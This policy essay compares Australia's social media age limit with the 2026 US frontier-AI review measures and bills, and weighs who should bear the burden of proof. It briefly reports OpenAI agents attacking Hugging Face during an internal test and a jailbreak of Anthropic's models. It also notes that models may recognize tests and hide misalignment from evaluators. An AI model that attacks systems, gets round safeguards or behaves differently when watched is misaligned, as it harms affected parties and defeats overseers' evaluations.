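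Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, are challenging the law itself. They argue that it takes away children's freedom of political communication, which Australia's constitution implies. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government replied that the burden on political communication was "indirect in nature and modest in extent", according to Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026). That description is fair for a child who wants to read about politics, since much of the material is open to anyone, but a 15-year-old who wants to post an opinion has lost the main places to do it. The High Court heard the case on 3 and 4 November and will probably take months to rule.

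### Acting while researchers disagreed

When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the age limit in November 2024, he said "social media is doing harm to our kids". In court two years later, the government's lawyers listed seven risks from the platforms' design: addictive use, poor sleep, depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts, worse eating disorders and worse ADHD symptoms.

Researchers dispute how much social media harms teenagers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. Neither side's evidence settles the matter, because a small average effect can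 hide serious harm to a minority, and unhappy teenagers may use social media more.

The government could justify a precaution without winning this argument. It compared the age limit to minimum drinking ages (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Drinking ages apply without proof that alcohol would harm a particular 15-year-old, and they remain in force even though some 15-year-olds drink. The comparison is weaker on the evidence, because researchers know far more about how alcohol affects the body than about how Instagram affects the mind.

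Supporters have another argument that holds even if the average harm is small. A parent who keeps one child off social media may cut that child off from friends, so parents give in and nobody leaves. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) measured this effect in an economic experiment with American university students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up, because many stayed only as long as the others did. The students were adults, but the pressure to join one's friends is probably at least as strong at 13.

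### The main objections

In October 2024 more than 140 Australian academics and other experts signed an open letter calling an age limit "too blunt an instrument". One of the main worries is isolation. A gay teenager in a small town, or one with a rare illness, may know nobody nearby in the same position and may have found friends online. The law exempts messaging apps such as WhatsApp, so teenagers can still keep in touch with people they already know, but it is harder for them to meet new ones. Some teachers have reported that students seemed relieved to be off social media. The age limit may isolate some children and relieve others, but it applies to all of them in the same way.

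Evasion makes the isolation worse for children who comply. Nobody misses the conversation on Snapchat if a whole class leaves, but if four out of five children with accounts keep them, which is roughly what eSafety found, the one who leaves is worse off than under a law that everyone obeyed. The students in the TikTok experiment would have paid to have everyone leave, not just a fifth of users.

Age checks also create a privacy risk for adults as well as children, because a platform cannot pick out the under-16s without estimating everyone's age. For many users it can do this from information it already has, but others must send a selfie or a document. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had been handling for age checks. Australia's rule about destroying the data reduces this risk if companies and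 their contractors follow it. Children who evade the checks reduce the benefit without reducing the privacy risk.

Renee Jones, whose son was originally a plaintiff in the High Court case, told reporters that she feared what social media does to young people but thought the law would leave them ignorant of its dangers. Her objection would be stronger if children learned caution mainly by having accounts at 13. But they might learn as much at 16, when they are more mature, and nobody seems to have tested which age is better.

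An age limit can still do some good even if many children evade it, because each child who stays off a harmful app benefits. Partly containing the spread of a dangerous AI model is worth much less.

### A childhood cannot be repeated

The harm is irreversible for each child. Someone who was too anxious or tired to enjoy being 14 can get treatment later but can't be 14 again. The harm isn't catastrophic for society, though, because the losses fall on separate families and a country can absorb them.

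The same reasoning also counts against the law, because a teenager who spends a lonely year without their online friends can't get that year back either. Australia has about a million 13- to 15-year-olds. If accounts would do lasting harm to one in 200 of them, a law that worked perfectly would spare 5,000. If one in 100 would lose their main source of support, the same law would hurt 10,000. The comparison also depends on how severe each loss is, and the government didn't have good figures for either frequency or severity.

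Australia's decision is easier to defend because Parliament can repeal the law, and children could then open accounts the same day. Since most platforms already refused under-13s, the law delays a child who followed the rules by at most three years, and a 15-year-old by less than one. If the 2027 review finds that the law does more harm than good, some children will have gone without accounts for part of their adolescence, but Parliament can lift the restriction for those who come after them. A developer that releases an open-weight model and later finds it dangerous cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

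Laws of this kind could realistically be repealed. *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal a newer online safety law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, if his party wins the 2028 election. He has not made that promise about the age limit. Even if the age limit were repealed, platforms might still have the systems they built to estimate every user's age, and a later government could use them for other purposes. This is part of what opponents of the age limit mean when they call it a step towards censorship.

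### Two decades after Facebook

Other governments are following Australia before the effects of its law are known. By June 2026, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were advancing similar laws, according to Xinhua, though not all had passed them. A country that waits for the 2027 review could copy whatever works and avoid the weak age checks, but some of its teenagers would reach the minimum age before a law took effect.

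Australia's Parliament went further on 25 November 2026, when it passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires companies to reduce foreseeable harms before they occur. The Act covers games and AI chatbots as well as social media. The maximum penalty is 5% of a company's global revenue, or about $10 billion for Meta. The US ambassador objected that vaguely defined harms and penalties of that size would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Albanese told Parliament that the dangers "were unforeseen when the digital world was young" but are now easy to recognize.

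Australia's minimum age for social media shows that a government can consider precaution suitable for diffuse harm. But Australia acted late, and with far more evidence than anyone has about an AI catastrophe. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, 19 years before the age limit took effect. By the time Australia acted, researchers had studied millions of users, former employees had published internal documents, and a generation of parents had watched their children use the apps. The government was still uncertain about the size of the harm, but many families said they had already seen it.

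## Approval before release: the US proposals and interventions of 2026

In June 2026, the US government set up reviews of frontier models before release and made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using. It had no record comparable to the two decades of experience with social media that Australia had when it set its age limit. Congress is now considering several bills that would put a similar system into law.

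### The June order and the withdrawal

In June President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order does not authorize the government to require a licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A leaked earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, would have allowed 90 days (*Trump signs executive order for AI testing*).

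On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reported that Fable 5 would be back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

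The government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold for danger. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

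On 26 June, two weeks after the administration's intervention with Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The executive order did not compel OpenAI to agree, but OpenAI's main competitor still had two models under export controls. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* called the result licensing in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the review framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so the public cannot check what a model must do to pass.

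A company ordinarily learns what a licence requires before it goes ahead. Anthropic learned of its licence requirement only after releasing its models, when customers already depended on them. The government could still reverse the release because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. It could not have recalled an open-weight model, and its framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

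The legal basis is also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter stretched laws on transferring technology to cover the mere use of a model. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not create compulsory licensing without authority from an existing or new law, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

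### The proposals

California's and New York's laws require developers to disclose risks but do not let the state stop a release. Anthropic had supported such laws, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* it argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors, seven weeks after its discussion draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

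Two stronger proposals followed around the start of December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them with the revised FRONTIER Act in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

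Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part. On 30 November its chief executive outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, summarizes the plan's five principles.

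| Proposal | What triggers review | Who decides | How long release can be delayed | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | A Commerce Department regulator, relying on independent testers | Until the regulator approves | The developer must satisfy the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned internal use or release | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside the company | Until the model meets federal standards and any block ends | The developer must meet the standards; the Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
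| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation of an advanced model | A Commerce Department regulator, relying on independent testers | For as long as a government block lasts | The government must find the model dangerous, since there are no binding federal standards to meet |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | A government attempt to block a model | A court | No government block without a court ruling | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
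| Amodei's plan | The start of training or internal use, and release | The government or licensed testers | Until safety and security match the model's capabilities | The developer must show that they do |

None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

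The SAFE AI Act would also start slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. If the Act became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

For now, the government mostly relies on the companies' cooperation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the main AI companies signed an agreement at the White House on 29 September to police themselves. A White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

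### Who has to prove what

Evidence about catastrophic AI risk is usually unclear, so the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. If a developer needs approval and cannot show that its model is safe enough, it cannot release the model. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and if it failed, the developer could go ahead.

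Suppose 100 models each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and nobody can find out more. A regulator that approves a model only if the chance is below 1% will block all 100, about 95 of which are safe. Given the same evidence, a court that blocks a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous will allow all 100, including about five dangerous ones.

Whether it is worse to block a safe model or release a dangerous one depends on the stakes. If a release would bring benefits worth $10 billion and a dangerous model would cause a loss of $1 trillion, blocking is better whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. If the loss were $20 billion, the threshold would be 50%, which is the more-likely-than-not standard. Courts use that standard in ordinary civil cases because wrongly favouring either side is about equally bad, whereas in the $1 trillion example releasing a dangerous model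 is far worse than blocking a safe one.

Requiring the danger to be "imminent" makes the government's case even harder to prove. A terrorist might need a year to turn a model's advice into a weapon, so on the day of release the government might be unable to show that an attack was close. By the time it could show this, the developer of an open-weight model could no longer recall it.

The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer looks for problems. A developer that needs approval has a reason to run demanding tests, because it has to show that its model is safe. If the government has to prove danger instead, the developer may be better off skipping a test that could produce the government's best evidence. Outsiders can't easily make up for the missing tests, since the developer controls the model and most of the records.

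American drug law shows how much the default matters. Under a 1938 law, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. Doctors in other countries then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling any new drug, so keeping unsafe drugs off the market no longer depended on an official objecting in time.

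Asbestos shows what can happen when the government has the burden of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but in 1991 an appeals court struck down most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. Asbestos was already known to cause cancer, whereas an AI regulator with a similar burden would have to prove its case about a catastrophe that had never happened.

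The First Amendment may still require the government to bear the burden of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films, holding that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected and that a court must be able to review the decision promptly. If courts treat a model's code or outputs as speech, they may apply similar rules to AI licensing. Courts have not settled whether code and outputs are speech in this context, and the comparison to film is weak for a model that can carry out a cyberattack.

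Congress could also divide the burden of proof. American merger law makes companies report large mergers and usually wait 30 days, after which the government has to go to court to stop the deal. An AI law could likewise let a regulator briefly delay a closed model's release on modest evidence, but require stronger evidence for a longer block. Open-weight models would need a different rule, because a mistaken release could not be undone. Congress could require their developers to show safety throughout the review.

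Some AI companies now accept much of the burden of proof, at least in public. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen. Amodei's plan would block models whose safety had not kept pace with their capabilities, which nearly reverses the standard in the bill his company was circulating six weeks earlier. But his plan is only an outline, and the burden could easily shift back when somebody drafts the text.

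### Is release too late?

Approval at release suits products that do little harm before anyone buys them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered that test. The models that developers do not release may also be the most dangerous. VandeHei and Allen describe reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. A regulator that reviews only releases would not examine those models unless the companies asked to release them.

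Unreleased models can also produce dangerous knowledge. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but Anthropic's staff, or anyone who stole the model or the results, would have had the same access to a practical attack.

The MONITOR Act requires approval for release. The SAFE AI Act draft would also have evaluators test a model before its developer used it internally, so that testing covers the period when the model might help to build its successor. The draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies limit how fast capabilities grow and keep a required level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

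Amodei's plan would apply earliest in a model's development. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

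This waiting period would matter most if AI research sped up sharply. If a developer needs 180 days to build each model with its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle by half, to 270 days. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would quadruple the cycle to 120 days. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

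Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, which would lengthen the 30-day cycle by less than half. The company allows safety and security work during the wait. It has also delayed training its next model from November until at least January, to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. Anthropic made these decisions voluntarily and can reverse them, which is a good reason to put such rules into law if they are worth having.

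Before training starts there is no model to test, so an assessor has to rely on the developer's plans and security, and on the behaviour of earlier models. A regulator can decide which plans to examine based on how much computing power the training will use, which the developer knows in advance. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that developers can stay just below a computing threshold, and that better algorithms or later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous without crossing it. The article recommends using the threshold as a first screen, then testing what the model can do.

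Training is also harder to supervise than release. A company releases a major model a few times a year, but its researchers start new experiments every day, and requiring an official to approve each one would halt the work. Embedded evaluators are more practical because they could watch for dangerous behaviour during training and ask for a formal review only when they found it. In July, an embedded evaluator might have connected the warnings that different OpenAI teams had seen, provided they could make the company listen.

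There is a good case for reviewing models before internal use as well as before release. By then evaluators have a finished model to test, and the developer has not yet given it access to sensitive systems or used it to build a successor. The rule for training should be narrower, with security requirements before training starts and a power to stop it if something goes wrong.

### Objections and replies

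David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the plan would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use. His point about fixed costs is sound, since a $20 million annual bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion but 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

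Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would avoid these costs. But the exemption would also leave out smaller models that people can download and modify, which worry safety advocates. A regulator could cover those models with a capability test, and require a small company to pay for a full review only if its model was unusually dangerous.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to Amodei's role for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow down. A rule that slows everyone equally could help preserve its lead. Karpf supports regulation but does not want the industry to regulate itself. In September, advocacy organisations likewise urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent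 audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Watching who writes the standards therefore seems sensible, both because of the risk of capture and because Anthropic's leaked bill differs from Amodei's public plan.

Delay also deprives users of a new model's benefits, but early access for trusted partners reduces the loss. Hospitals and software companies could start using a closed model while the review continued, although the government would then decide who got an advantage over competitors. Stratfor warns that release limits could also help Chinese rivals. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a 30-day review would use up little of that lead, but a year-long one could use up all of it.

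The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is the best evidence for the objection about arbitrary power. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the directive, the government had not published it. Transformer noted that the administration already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell whether safety was the motive. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that whoever inherits any such power will use it as a political weapon. It prefers a voluntary arrangement in which developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. That would need no new law, but a company could refuse to share a model, or release it despite a bad result.

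Rejecting the bills would not remove this power, because the Commerce Department has already used it. A law could limit it by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court. The law could also keep the people who test a model separate from political appointees. A determined president could still pressure a company, but these rules would make the pressure easier to see and challenge. Lawmakers who fear arbitrary power therefore have a reason to support a carefully written statute, even if they would have preferred no licensing.

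Even a good statute would need enough competent testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing one proposal for approval before release, concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier labs to cover, having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act draft relies on government testing, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations.

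Tests can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe, and more testers would not change that. If 1,000 attacks on a model's safeguards all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attacks would work, but they learn little about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Tests for hidden misalignment are even weaker because a model may recognize that it is being tested.

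A regulator should require evidence suited to a model's capabilities, rather than refuse every model or approve any that passes the existing tests. For a weaker model, the developer can argue, as METR did about Anthropic's, that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe even if it is misaligned. For a stronger one, the developer would need other evidence, such as secure weights, limited access to important systems, and monitoring that outsiders had tried to defeat. If that evidence was poor, approval would have to wait. Critics call this a ban on the most capable models. It would be one until somebody could make a convincing case for their safety, but supporters of approval think developers should not release models without such a case.

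Approval would leave open who pays if the regulator was wrong. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own because it gives companies the wrong incentives. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That would give developers a reason to keep looking for faults after approval, at least for harms they could afford to pay for.
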